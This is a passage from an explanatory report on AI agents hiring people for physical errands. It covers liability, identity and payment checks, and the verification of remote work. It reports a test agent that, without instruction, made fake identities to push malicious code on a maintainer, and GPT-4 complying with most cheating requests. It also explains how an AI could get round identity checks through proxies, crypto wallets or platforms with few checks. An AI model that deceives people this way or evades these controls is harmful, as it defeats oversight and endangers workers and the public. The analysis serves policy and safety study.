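People resisted much more in a study with a different design. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 975 people carry out other participants' written instructions in the die-roll game and paid them a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. Some of the writers asked outright for as much cheating as possible. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that 42 per cent of people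 complied with such requests, against 93 per cent for the language model GPT-4. In a game about evading tax, 26 per cent of people complied.

The gap between 87 and 42 per cent probably has something to do with what people lost by refusing. In the die-roll game, a person could refuse by reporting the true number and lose only the bonus, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers had to give up the job. Those workers had also done a paid job for the same client before, which may have made the second request seem more normal.

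Higher pay can overcome some of the reluctance. In *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015) hired workers for one online task and asked them to pass on information from another. About a third handed over potentially sensitive material, and raising the pay doubled that share.

People gave the instructions in all three studies. Mehta and Deshkumar's count of applications on RentAHuman shows that dubious bounties attract applicants, but not how many people read one and chose not to apply. An experiment that offered real workers the same dubious job from an AI and from a person would show how often they refuse each.

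### Why refusals rarely become reports

A Mechanical Turk worker who reported the Covid job would have lost the $1.20 and gained nothing. Cohn and colleagues asked 400 experienced workers to predict how many workers in 100 would accept the job. The workers predicted 70 as things stood, and 58 if the site paid people who reported the job a reward worth 10 per cent of its price.

There is little good data on how many workers report unethical tasks. *Amazon Mechanical Jerk*, a HuffPost piece by an outside contributor, describes an informal survey of 105 American workers on Mechanical Turk. Sixty-eight per cent had met a task they thought unethical, such as voting for something in a contest for pay. Of those, 39 per cent had reported one to Amazon, or about a quarter of everyone surveyed. Workers who looked into their clients' backgrounds were no more likely to report than the rest.

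A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. If the student tells the police that a stranger pays her to photograph a loading bay, an officer may reasonably ask what the crime is. Her report becomes useful if a second student reports something similar, or if the warehouse has already had a break-in. Undercover officers are the exception, since they routinely report to colleagues who are waiting for the information.

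### The bomb factory at Oak Ridge

Many people on the Manhattan Project did not understand what they were working on. At its Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women, many of them just out of high school, turned knobs to keep a needle in the right place. They were separating uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each person to know only what the job required. This did not always make their work worse. According to Kenneth Nichols, the officer in charge of the Manhattan District, the women produced more than the scientists who had developed the machines, because the scientists kept stopping to find out why the needle had moved.

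Several things made such ignorance possible. Few people had heard of enriched uranium, so operators were unlikely to recognise what they were making. Trainloads of material went into the plants and almost nothing visible came out. Above all, everyone knew who the employer was. Because the country was at war, the government had an obvious reason for secrecy, and a worker who wondered about the needle could assume that the work was helping to win the war. Workers hired secretly by an AI would not know who employed them or see an obvious reason for the secrecy, so it would look suspicious.

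The secrecy also had drawbacks for the army. Its agents investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk. At Oak Ridge, staff did not know what they were handling and stored uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, until scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory got permission to explain the danger. The physicist Richard Feynman later described a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who did calculations without knowing their purpose. They solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after the laboratory told them about the bomb. Feynman may have embellished the story, and better methods also sped up the work, but the soldiers reportedly invented some of those methods themselves once they knew what the calculations were for. Timothy B. Lee's claim that helpers need to know why they are doing a task therefore holds up rather well for calculation, though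 not for turning a knob.

Most of the workforce learned the purpose of their work on 6 August 1945, from the news that the bomb had been dropped, but the Soviet government had known for years. Its best-known source, Klaus Fuchs, was a physicist at Los Alamos who understood the design, so restrictions on the women at the panels could not have stopped him.

### The prank at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. He died on the way to hospital. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were taking part in a hidden-camera show.

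The women said that men posing as producers had recruited them weeks earlier and paid them to play tricks on strangers in public places. The victims were startled, the women apologised and nothing bad happened. The attack used much the same movement as the tricks. Many of the handlers in earlier cases led their recruits from small tasks to serious ones, but these women could believe they were still doing the small task, and each rehearsal gave them another reason to think it harmless.

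The deception needed to last only until the liquid touched his face. Cameras had filmed the attack, and police arrested both women within three days, Huong when she returned to the airport. Her lawyers argued that a murderer would not have gone back. Prosecutors replied that both women had hurried off to wash their hands, as if they knew about the poison. A judge found enough evidence of a conspiracy for the trial to continue. In March 2019, after lobbying by Indonesia, prosecutors dropped the charge against Siti Aisyah without giving a reason. Huong pleaded guilty to causing hurt by dangerous means and left prison that May, and no court ruled on what the two women had believed.

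Four North Korean suspects flew out of Malaysia on the day of the killing. They had met the women in person and, according to the defence, put the liquid on the women's hands. An AI without a body could have hired actresses by message for a prank, but it would have needed someone to handle the poison, and that person would have had to know what it was.

### Guilt when nobody meant the crime

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, analyzes such cases mostly under English law. A person who carries out a crime without knowing it is an innocent agent, and whoever set them to work is guilty instead. In an old case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but his wife was not guilty because she did not know about the poison.

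A worker who helps with somebody else's crime is guilty only if they know what an English judge in 1950 called "the essential matters" of the offence. They need not know every detail, and wilful blindness may count as knowledge. Recklessness, which means seeing a risk and unreasonably taking it, is enough for only some offences.

The innocent-agent rule assumes that a guilty person, like Saunders, is behind the innocent one. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to make money, and the agent, without being told to break the law, sets up a fraud and hires people for the errands. The user did not intend a fraud, the developer did not foresee it, the workers did not know about it, and the law does not treat software as a person who can be guilty. JURIST gives a more ordinary example, in which workers help with stalking without realising it. An agent that has to find out someone's daily routine asks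 one worker to report when a person leaves a building, another to photograph a second address, and a third to note which car is parked outside yet another address.

Krook assesses the liability of four parties (user, AI, developer and worker) in five situations, which gives 20 outcomes. Only one is clear guilt, for a user who orders a crime. Ten depend on what somebody knew or intended, and nine are no liability. This count makes the gap in liability look wider than it is. Five of the nine concern the AI itself, which no court could punish anyway, and a victim needs only one guilty party per crime. Another concerns a user whom the police cannot identify, which is a problem of evidence, not law. The real gap is the case where an AI agent turns to crime by itself and hires people who suspect nothing.

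The gap is a little wider than Krook allows in one respect, because he relies on a rule that the UK Supreme Court abandoned in 2016. Under that rule, a user who ordered one crime was guilty of a larger one if they foresaw that it might happen, whereas foresight is now only evidence of intent.

Krook warns that when the user is unknown, the worker may be the only person the police can find, and the police will be tempted to charge them. The two women in Kuala Lumpur stood trial for murder while the men who had hired them were abroad.

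### Would liability make workers more careful?

Krook wants to close the gap partly by requiring workers to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents, and by holding workers and users strictly liable for commonly known risks. Under strict liability, a person is legally responsible for the harm regardless of what they knew or intended.

The threat of losing something seems to change behaviour. The forecasters in Cohn and colleagues' survey expected acceptance of the Covid job to fall from 70% to 49% if the site suspended workers who took unethical jobs, a bigger drop than for any other measure. But this was a prediction, and it concerned a job that was plainly wrong from its instructions. Christina Chapman kept depositing cheques even though she knew she could go to federal prison.

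The risk of a fine is a weak deterrent for small errands. Suppose a job pays $25, the fine for helping a crime is $5,000 and the authorities catch one criminal job in ten. A worker who cares only about money should accept unless the chance that the job is criminal exceeds 5 per cent (0.05 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $25). Raising the fine lowers that threshold, but workers will also turn down honest clients whose errands look a little odd.

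A duty to ask questions would help only where the worker can check the answer. SCOPE's staff had a plausible but false answer, and an AI can easily produce one for any errand. Liability is more likely to influence wilfully blind workers, because they already have suspicions to act on.

Punishing workers who knew nothing could also discourage reporting. A student who realises in the third week that her photographs are for burglars would have to confess to two weeks of helping them. An exemption for people who report promptly would remove that obstacle and give a worried worker a reason to go to the police before anyone else on the job did.

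Strict liability makes more sense for users. Krook compares them to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who in English law pays for the damage it does even if the keeper wasn't careless. A user can choose the agent, limit its spending and read its messages to workers, none of which the worker can do.

### Which tasks give their purpose away

Some tasks cannot be assigned without revealing the wrongdoing to the worker, such as falsifying a death count, attending an interview as someone else or setting fire to a depot. Dividing the job into parts does not help, because someone still has to be asked to do the wrongful part. The employer has to find people who will do it knowingly, and the experiments suggest that such people are not scarce when the wrong is minor.

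Other tasks are the same whether the client is honest or dishonest. Turning a knob, machining a casing, posting a parcel and photographing a door all have ordinary uses, and a worker learns nothing more by studying the task closely. The worker may learn more from the terms, such as an offer of $5,300 a month to repack parcels at home, which is more than that work normally pays.

Repeating a task can also reveal its purpose to the worker. One photograph of a loading bay means little, but after 30 evenings the student knows when the guard goes home and can see that her client wants to know this too. The AI could send a different person each evening, but it would then have to recruit 30 people instead of one, tell each one where to stand, and leave behind 30 sets of messages and payments.

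The purpose of such a task stays hidden only until the harm becomes public. A worker who photographed a warehouse's loading bay in March and reads about a burglary there in April can give the police a name, a date and a chat history. The report would come too late to prevent the burglary, but it could make it harder for the AI to hire again.

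## Identity checks on employers, companies and payments

A worker who takes a chat history to the police gives them an account name and a record of a payment. Whether these lead to the client depends on who checked the client's identity before the money moved. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require banks and some other firms to establish who their customers are. An AI has no passport, so these rules look like a serious obstacle to its holding money and paying people.

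But each firm has to identify only its own customers, and the client and the worker are often customers of different firms. Suppose an unknown client owes a worker $100 for attaching a weather sensor to a roof. The client may pay by bank card through a gig platform, which sends the money to the worker's bank, or may pay in cryptocurrency. The table covers both routes.

| Where the money is | Who has to be identified | What remains unknown |
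| --- | --- | --- |
| Client's bank account or card | The account holder | Whether another person or a program is spending the money |
| Client's company, if American | Its main owners, but only to its bank | Whether the named owners are really in charge |
| Gig platform | Usually the worker, sometimes the client | What the job is for |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | The customer who buys or sells coins | Who controls a private wallet at the other end |
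| Stablecoin issuer | Whoever buys coins from the issuer or redeems them | Who held the coins in between |
| Worker's bank or payment firm | The worker | Who ordered the work |

Workers need to spend their pay on living expenses such as rent and groceries, so a bank or payment firm nearly always learns who they are. The client only has to send money, and can more easily avoid identity checks.

### Bank accounts and company owners

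The American rules come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and additions Congress made after the September 2001 attacks. A bank must collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, verify the customer's identity, and keep the details for five years after the account closes. The law does not treat software as a person, so an AI cannot be the customer. It can still spend from an account a person or company has opened, as Luna does in San Francisco with its company card.

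The bank makes this check when the account is opened and does not check who enters the card number afterwards. The worker learns very little of what the bank finds out. In the TaskRabbit test, the ARC researchers gave GPT-4 a debit card whose issuer presumably knew who they were, but the account they gave it was in the false name Mary Brown.

A client can also put a company between itself and the bank. American banks must ask a new company customer who runs it and who owns at least 25 per cent of it. Congress tried to add a second record of ownership with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required a large share of companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. Leddy writes in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* that supporters said the reports would help expose the abuse of shell companies.

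The Treasury has since stopped requiring this of American companies. It exempted them in an interim rule in March 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) reports that the final rule took effect on 14 August 2026. Only some companies formed abroad and registered in an American state still have to report. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans had already filed, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

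An investigator who has only the name of an American company must now usually find its bank and ask there. A front company buying missile parts would have been unlikely to report its real customer, so the loss is easy to exaggerate. But a false report would have been an offence in itself, which prosecutors could have charged without proving what the parts were for.

### Platforms know more about workers than about clients

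TaskRabbit checks the identity of everyone who registers to work. Two outside firms run the checks (TaskRabbit, *Identity Verification Process*), and applicants photograph an identity document and their face (TaskRabbit, *When Will I Need to Verify My Identity?*). TaskRabbit's *Global Terms of Service* (2024) provide for identity and criminal checks on workers but mention none on clients, who give contact details and promise to use their legal names.

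The same terms let a client appoint someone else to book a task and direct the worker, who may follow that person's instructions as if the client had given them. A worker can therefore properly take orders from someone whose name is not on the account, though the drafters presumably had a spouse or an assistant in mind.

Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, treats clients and freelancers more equally. It may ask a client for a government identity document, a selfie or video call, a phone number and confirmation of location. A client who does not comply within seven days may be unable to post jobs. But clients have to do this only when Upwork asks, and the rules for freelancers are stricter. A freelancer's name must match on the identity document, payout account and tax records, and Upwork can stop a freelancer who fails the check from withdrawing money already earned.

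Other services also focus their identity checks on workers. Smartcat, a marketplace for translators, has required an identity document and a face scan from new freelancers since 29 April 2026. Revolut's *GlobalHire Terms and Conditions* make the company responsible for checking the identity of the person hired.

The imbalance has ordinary causes. Workers receive the money, so payment and tax rules require their names. Remitly's *Freelancer Identity Verification*, for example, tells freelancers that the law requires the money-transfer company to identify them. TaskRabbit also sends workers into people's homes, and it can reasonably assume that a bank has identified a client who pays by card. These arrangements protect clients from bad workers much more than they protect workers from bad clients. For example, TaskRabbit forbids anyone it has suspended from returning under another name, but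 it can enforce a ban more easily against people whose identity documents it has checked.

Clients on RentAHuman often ask workers to prove who they are. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) had two people independently code listings collected on 31 May 2026, and a third settled disagreements. In 241 (31 per cent) of 779 task listings, nearly all on RentAHuman, clients asked for something that identified the worker. In 190, they asked workers to sign in to, verify or post from an account elsewhere, and in 80 they asked for evidence of a purchase, receipt or balance.

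These figures cover what clients advertised and don't show what workers handed over. Clients had already cancelled more than half of the listings, and a request for something that identifies a worker may not be for a passport. Keyword rules that YeckehZaare ran for comparison caught only 25 of the 241 requests, so a platform that wanted to restrict them would need a better method than a list of forbidden words.

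A worker who complies with one of these requests gives personal details to a client who may never have been identified, which is the same risk the parcel reshippers took when they uploaded their passports.

### Self-held wallets and where the money leaves them

RentAHuman accepts cryptocurrency, which people can keep in a self-held wallet, a program or device that stores the secret keys to their coins. A person or a program can create these keys on an ordinary computer without a company's permission. Most cryptocurrencies record payments on a public ledger, but it identifies the two sides by strings of characters instead of names.

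An AI could therefore hold cryptocurrency and pay a worker without being identified. It would still have to get the coins from somebody, and the worker would eventually want to spend them. Few landlords accept cryptocurrency, so the worker would probably sell the coins through an exchange, a company that trades them for ordinary money. The exchange would ask for identification, which the worker, not the AI, would again have to provide. Investigators can also follow payments on the public ledger, which one specialist used to trace a broker's payments to three saboteurs in Europe.

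When one exchange sends cryptocurrency to another, it must also pass on the names of the sender and the recipient. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering, extended this "travel rule" to cryptocurrency in 2019. The United States applies it from $3,000 upwards, well above the $25 median price on RentAHuman in February. The EU has applied it to transfers of any size between crypto firms since 30 December 2024.

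The travel rule works less well with a self-held wallet, because there is no firm at the other end to check the name. A European exchange must then collect the details from its own customer. If the transfer is over €1,000, the exchange must also assess whether the wallet belongs to that customer.

The EU's main anti-money-laundering regulation, adopted in 2024, applies from 10 July 2027. It will bar crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts and require them to identify even one-off customers. People will still be allowed to keep crypto in wallets they control themselves.

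### Stablecoins and the power to freeze them

A worker who wants pay with a predictable dollar value is likely to prefer a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency such as USDC that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money. The GENIUS Act, a US law on stablecoins passed in July 2025, treats approved issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act and requires them to identify customers, prevent money laundering and obey sanctions (FinCEN, 2026). The law takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

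In April 2026, FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office proposed rules on money laundering and sanctions for stablecoin issuers. In June, FinCEN and four banking regulators published *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a proposal open for public comment until 21 August. In August, Wolters Kluwer (2026) still described the rules as proposals and noted that they mostly extend existing duties to a new kind of firm.

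An issuer deals directly with the people and companies that buy coins from it or redeem them. Someone who receives USDC from another wallet and passes it on may never have contact with the issuer, so the issuer learns little about most of the wallets a coin goes through by identifying its customers. The April proposal also covers later trading in the coins, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Issuers would need the technical means to block, freeze and reject forbidden transactions, as Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* explains.

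Freezing coins is probably more useful against a disembodied AI than checking identities. An issuer can freeze coins in a self-held wallet without knowing who owns them, which would stop the AI from paying anyone with them. But someone first has to tell the issuer which wallet to freeze, perhaps after a worker reports a job. Freezing also cannot recover what the AI has already spent, and bitcoin has no issuer to freeze it.

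### How AI systems have done on identity checks

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet and keep running. One of the 20 kinds of task simulated a simple identity check like those used in finance, and all seven models in the study failed it completely. But they were good at handling cryptocurrency and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. AISI concluded that the models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system "without human enablers", but expected later models to do substantially better on the identity check.

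AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 kinds of task. The best model's success rate on these rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. The report gives no separate score for identity checks, and the 11 kinds of task come from areas to do with copying a model and finding computers to run it, so the rise may not reflect any improvement at passing banks' checks.

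Models have improved so much since the 2025 failure that it is now poor evidence of what an AI can't do. A pass would not prove much about real banks either, because they can compare an application with records that a simple simulation leaves out.

An AI may also avoid such checks by using services without them. In July 2026 an agent in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests created several false online identities, without being told to, and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that a human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. The testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards, as ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) also notes, so the case does not show how often an ordinary agent would do this. But the accounts it used did not require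 a passport, and an AI looking for someone to run an errand could choose the platform with the fewest identity checks.

### Payment systems and identities for agents

Software companies are making it easier for agents to spend money. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let an AI carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data.

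These payment systems differ in how closely they tie a purchase to a person. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a digital mandate that sets out what the agent may buy. The seller can check the signature, and in a dispute the mandate is evidence of who gave the order and what they authorised. Coinbase's x402, released the same year, lets a program pay a website in stablecoins as part of an ordinary web request. The program needs a wallet with money in it but no account with the seller, so the payment by itself shows only which wallet paid.

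Some researchers want agents to carry identification of their own. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, so that anyone dealing with it can look up information about it and investigators know whom to contact. They think this is most worthwhile where systems make payments or contact real people, and an AI that hires workers does both. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose credentials that show which person an agent is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do.

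An identifier of this kind would work rather like a car's number plate. The police can use the plate to find out who owns the car, but a pedestrian cannot. Neither can tell from the plate where the car is going, and thieves can put a stolen plate on another car.

Identifiers could also give workers a better warning sign. Learning that a client had no registered owner would give a worker much more reason for suspicion than learning that it was software. But this would work only once most honest agents had identifiers, and platforms would have to turn away agents without them.

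With existing technology, a platform could identify the person behind an account before letting a program post jobs through it. On RentAHuman this would have taken very little work at first, since Mehta and Deshkumar traced the 99 bounties from programmatic channels to 28 distinct identifiers. Each identifier was an API key or an MCP connection, and one person could have had several, so there may have been fewer than 28 people to check.

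### A willing person with valid papers

Checks on clients would be most useful against people who do not plan to hide. Someone who tells an agent to make money and does not watch what it does has probably opened the account in their own name. If the agent hires people for a fraud, the police can at least find its owner. Joshua Krook's proposal to make users strictly liable depends on identifying them, because a court cannot order an unknown user to pay. JURIST points out that a platform's terms may disclaim responsibility for what agents post, so a victim may not be able to claim against the platform instead.

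A person with valid papers, whether willing or deceived, can pass identity checks on behalf of someone else. Facilitators did this for North Korean programmers, and money mules do it for fraudsters. A bank can therefore have a genuine passport on file without knowing who decides where the money goes.

An AI that cannot open an account has to recruit somebody who can, which adds to the cost of the work. If the account holder charged $254 a month, the average per company on one of Christina Chapman's invoices, that would be about ten times the price of a single $25 errand, but only about $2.50 per errand if spread over 100 of them. A check on clients might therefore stop someone from arranging one small job, but it would add only about a tenth to the cost of a large operation.

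But the larger operation has more to lose. If the platform notices something odd about one errand and closes the account, the other 99 stop too, and the AI has to find another person with valid papers. That person would take a greater risk than the workers who run the errands, because the police will probably visit the account holder first. The account holder can also tell the police who asked them to open the account.

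## How a remote employer checks physical work, and what errors cost

With the help of someone who has valid papers, an AI without a body can pay a worker, but it cannot see the work directly. If it hires someone to install a weather sensor on a roof, it learns about the result only from what people and instruments send back. The worker could send the message "all done" after fitting the sensor properly, after fitting it on the neighbour's roof by mistake, or without ever leaving home.

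Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* calls a person in this role a "Human API" because software queries the person for facts about the physical world as it would query another program. One user's agent reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. The automated phone-check bounties that Mehta and Deshkumar found on RentAHuman offered to pay for the same kind of service. Bhatt warns that the answers can get worse as the questions multiply. People with too many items to check may approve them all without reading, and people who know that software is monitoring them may leave out awkward facts.

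Postal audits show how common such omissions can be. The *Field Operations Service Review* (2025), by the US Postal Service's inspector general (USPS OIG), describes about 800,000 delayed items at 72 delivery offices, most of which the offices had not reported accurately. USPS OIG also found that, of 20 offices, ten had reported no delayed mail, nine too little and one the correct amount. Honest mistakes on a simple task seem to be much rarer. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes an audit in which carriers scanned more items than requested in about 2 per cent of cases, and fewer in a much smaller share. The two audits measure different things, but they suggest that a remote employer should worry most about reports where the truth would embarrass the worker or cost them money.

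### Photographs and locations

Most clients on RentAHuman ask for some proof. In the 779 task listings that YeckehZaare studied, clients asked for written confirmation in 58 per cent, a photograph in 37 per cent, a video in 27 per cent and evidence of location in 11 per cent. In about one in eight, they specified no proof or wanted only a brief acknowledgement. Requests for photographs were more common in listings with an agent or bot label than in those with a human label (57 against 35 per cent), and requests for evidence of location were less common (3 against 12 per cent). However, the 72 agent-labelled listings came from only 20 client names, so these differences may reflect the habits of a few clients.

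A photograph costs the client almost nothing, but it shows only what the worker chose to point the camera at, and the worker can now fake it entirely. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) describes a driver in Austin, Texas, who accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered, and sent an AI-made image of the food at the customer's front door. The customer posted the image online beside a photograph of his real door, which looked nothing like the one in the image, and DoorDash banned the driver.

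The customer could check the image because he lived there. A client on another continent might have compared it with a street-level photograph from an online map, but a forger can copy the door from the same map. Daily Dot quotes a commenter who suspected that this had happened. Others thought the story had to be false because they believed DoorDash's app accepts only live photographs, but drivers disputed that the app has this restriction. A live-photo rule would help, though a worker could still photograph a picture on a screen. A client can make forgery harder by waiting until the worker arrives, then asking for a new photograph that shows a particular word written on paper beside the sensor.

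Location data shows where a phone was. It is weaker evidence of what the phone's owner did there, but it is useful for choosing which jobs to inspect. Postal auditors chose to visit a branch in Encino, California, mainly because customers there had made more delivery enquiries per route than the district average. They had also looked at scans that carriers made away from the delivery address. Many of the errands an AI might order have no customer waiting for a parcel, so the AI would not have complaints to help it choose which jobs to inspect.

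Organised fraud happens even in services where customers are waiting for their deliveries. Fortune's *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025) reports that a former driver pleaded guilty to conspiring with others to make DoorDash pay for deliveries that never happened.

### Second workers, live video and sensors

An employer who doubts a photograph can send a second person to look. If each job costs $25, this doubles the price to $50. An employer with regular work can save money by checking one job in five at random, which adds about $5 per job. If one worker fakes every job, the employer has about a 67 per cent chance of finding out within five jobs (1 − 0.8⁵). Random checks do much less to deter cheating on a one-off job, because the worker may not want more work from that employer anyway.

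The second worker can also be wrong. In 82 per cent of cases, the two people who coded listings for YeckehZaare gave the same score for how much proof a listing demanded. The study paid its coders an average of $37 an hour. In a small town, the two workers may also know each other or be one person with two accounts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how AI agents hand over work, explains that if a worker passes part of the job to a helper, the employer must check both the worker's own part and whether the worker checked the helper's part properly.

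Live video lets the employer ask for another angle without warning. An AI could watch many workers at once, but it has to understand what it sees. *From Instructions to Assistance* (2026) tested whether eight models could tell, from frames of assembly videos and the relevant page of the manual, if the person had finished a step. They were right between 50 and 57 per cent of the time, when guessing would have scored about 50. These were older open models such as Qwen2-VL. AISI reports that in mid-2025 models first outperformed experts at answering beginners' questions about photographs of laboratory work. Recognising a finished step is probably much less of an obstacle now, but a model still can't check parts hidden from the camera, such as a nut on the far side of a bracket.

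The AI also has to notice an error in time. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses for industrial work, argues that what matters is whether help arrives before an error spreads. It adds that good scores on separate parts of such a system cannot replace evidence from real workplaces.

Some jobs produce evidence that a remote employer can check directly, such as whether Christina Chapman's laptops came online or whether a weather sensor is sending readings. A worker could leave the sensor on their own windowsill and it would still send readings, but comparing a few days of them with a nearby weather station's would probably reveal the problem. Extra sensors can be used to check other kinds of work, but somebody has to buy and install them, and the installation also has to be checked.

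Testing the finished product is often the most reliable check, because an instrument's reading doesn't depend on what the worker says about the work. But someone has to carry the product to the instrument and operate it, and a failed test may not show which step went wrong.

### What novices manage with AI help

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI could help unskilled people do difficult manual work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, for eight weeks of four-hour sessions in a biology lab. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading AI models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The rest had only the internet. The staff who measured the finished products with instruments did not know which group had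 made them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. On the core task with the highest success rate, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the group without it. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

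Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a hand movement that is hard to describe. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded a picture of their work. Unlike the assistants in this trial, an AI employer could demand a photograph at every step and refuse to continue without one.

A later analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), examined transcripts and notebooks from one of the core tasks. It found that the AI models had often given wrong advice, which may partly explain why they helped so little. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, which is 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per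 cent of the 29. An employer who checked only the requests would have approved 27 people whose last attempt could not have worked.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what current models could do, though only a new trial could measure how much more novices would complete with them. AISI reported in 2025 that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, especially if they used it more. Hong and colleagues found no link between the amount of AI use and success on the task where they looked for one.

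AI guidance did much better on short household tasks. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) had 12 students make tea, sandwiches and a quesadilla, and apply a tourniquet. In one version, an assistant using OpenAI's ChatGPT followed the work through a headset and gave instructions. The table shows the results for people doing a task for the first time.

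| Help | Successful attempts | Steps with an error | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 39% | 106 seconds |
| Paper instructions | 29% | 18% | 144 seconds |
| AI through a headset | 70% | 16% | 187 seconds |

People made errors in nearly the same share of steps with the AI as with paper, but succeeded far more often with the AI. It may have prevented the errors that ruin a task, or helped people recover from them. The samples were very small, though. Two successes in seven attempts would give the 29 per cent figure. The equipment cost $9,019, while the AI cost about a fifth of a cent per session. A worker on a $25 errand is unlikely to own such a headset, but a phone could do part of its job.

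*Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) reports another trial, in which people worked faster with headset guidance than with a paper manual, but there was no significant difference in errors.

Larger trials have been done with heart ultrasound. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) gave eight nurses with no ultrasound experience half a day of training and up to nine practice patients. The nurses then scanned 240 patients while specialised software showed them how to move the probe, and experts scanned the same patients without the software. Cardiologists who did not know who had made each scan judged all the nurses' scans good enough to answer the four main questions.

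The software also checked the work as it happened and recorded a clip automatically when the picture was good enough. Of these clips, 99.7 per cent were usable, compared with 40.5 per cent of those that nurses recorded by hand, no doubt partly because nurses recorded by hand when the software could not find a good picture. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that an earlier trial of the same kind tested whether images were adequate, not whether doctors reached the right diagnosis.

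Results were worse outside large hospitals. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026) followed ten beginners in rural Australia who scanned 181 patients with a different program. They got usable pictures from one position on the chest in 72 per cent of patients and from another in 55 per cent. Only 81 patients (45 per cent) had a complete scan. The standards were not identical, but in the hospital trial 78 to 98 per cent of the nurses' clips were usable, depending on the view.

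Two smaller studies found no immediate benefit for novices. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit*, novices took a median of 85 seconds to do an abdominal scan with AI and 53 without, and the pictures were no better with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users* (Lenning, Garrison and colleagues, 2026), guidance improved the pictures only for people who already had some experience.

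Ordinary distractions can also cause mistakes even when the instructions are good. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people assembled and operated products using AI-rewritten instructions, and their accuracy stayed below 50 per cent. Pop-up advertisements in an online manual had made several of them skip or reorder steps. An AI has even less control over what interrupts a worker it sends to a roof.

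### Twenty steps in a row

Long jobs can fail even when each step is fairly easy. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and any failure spoils the result. If failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another, the whole job succeeds about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰).

Now suppose the employer checks every step, catches 90 per cent of failures and has the worker redo each of those steps once. A step can then succeed on the first attempt, or on the second if the check catches the failure. Its chance of success is 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95), or about 99.3 per cent, and the whole job succeeds 86 per cent of the time.

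| Checking | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
| --- | --- |
| No checks | 36% |
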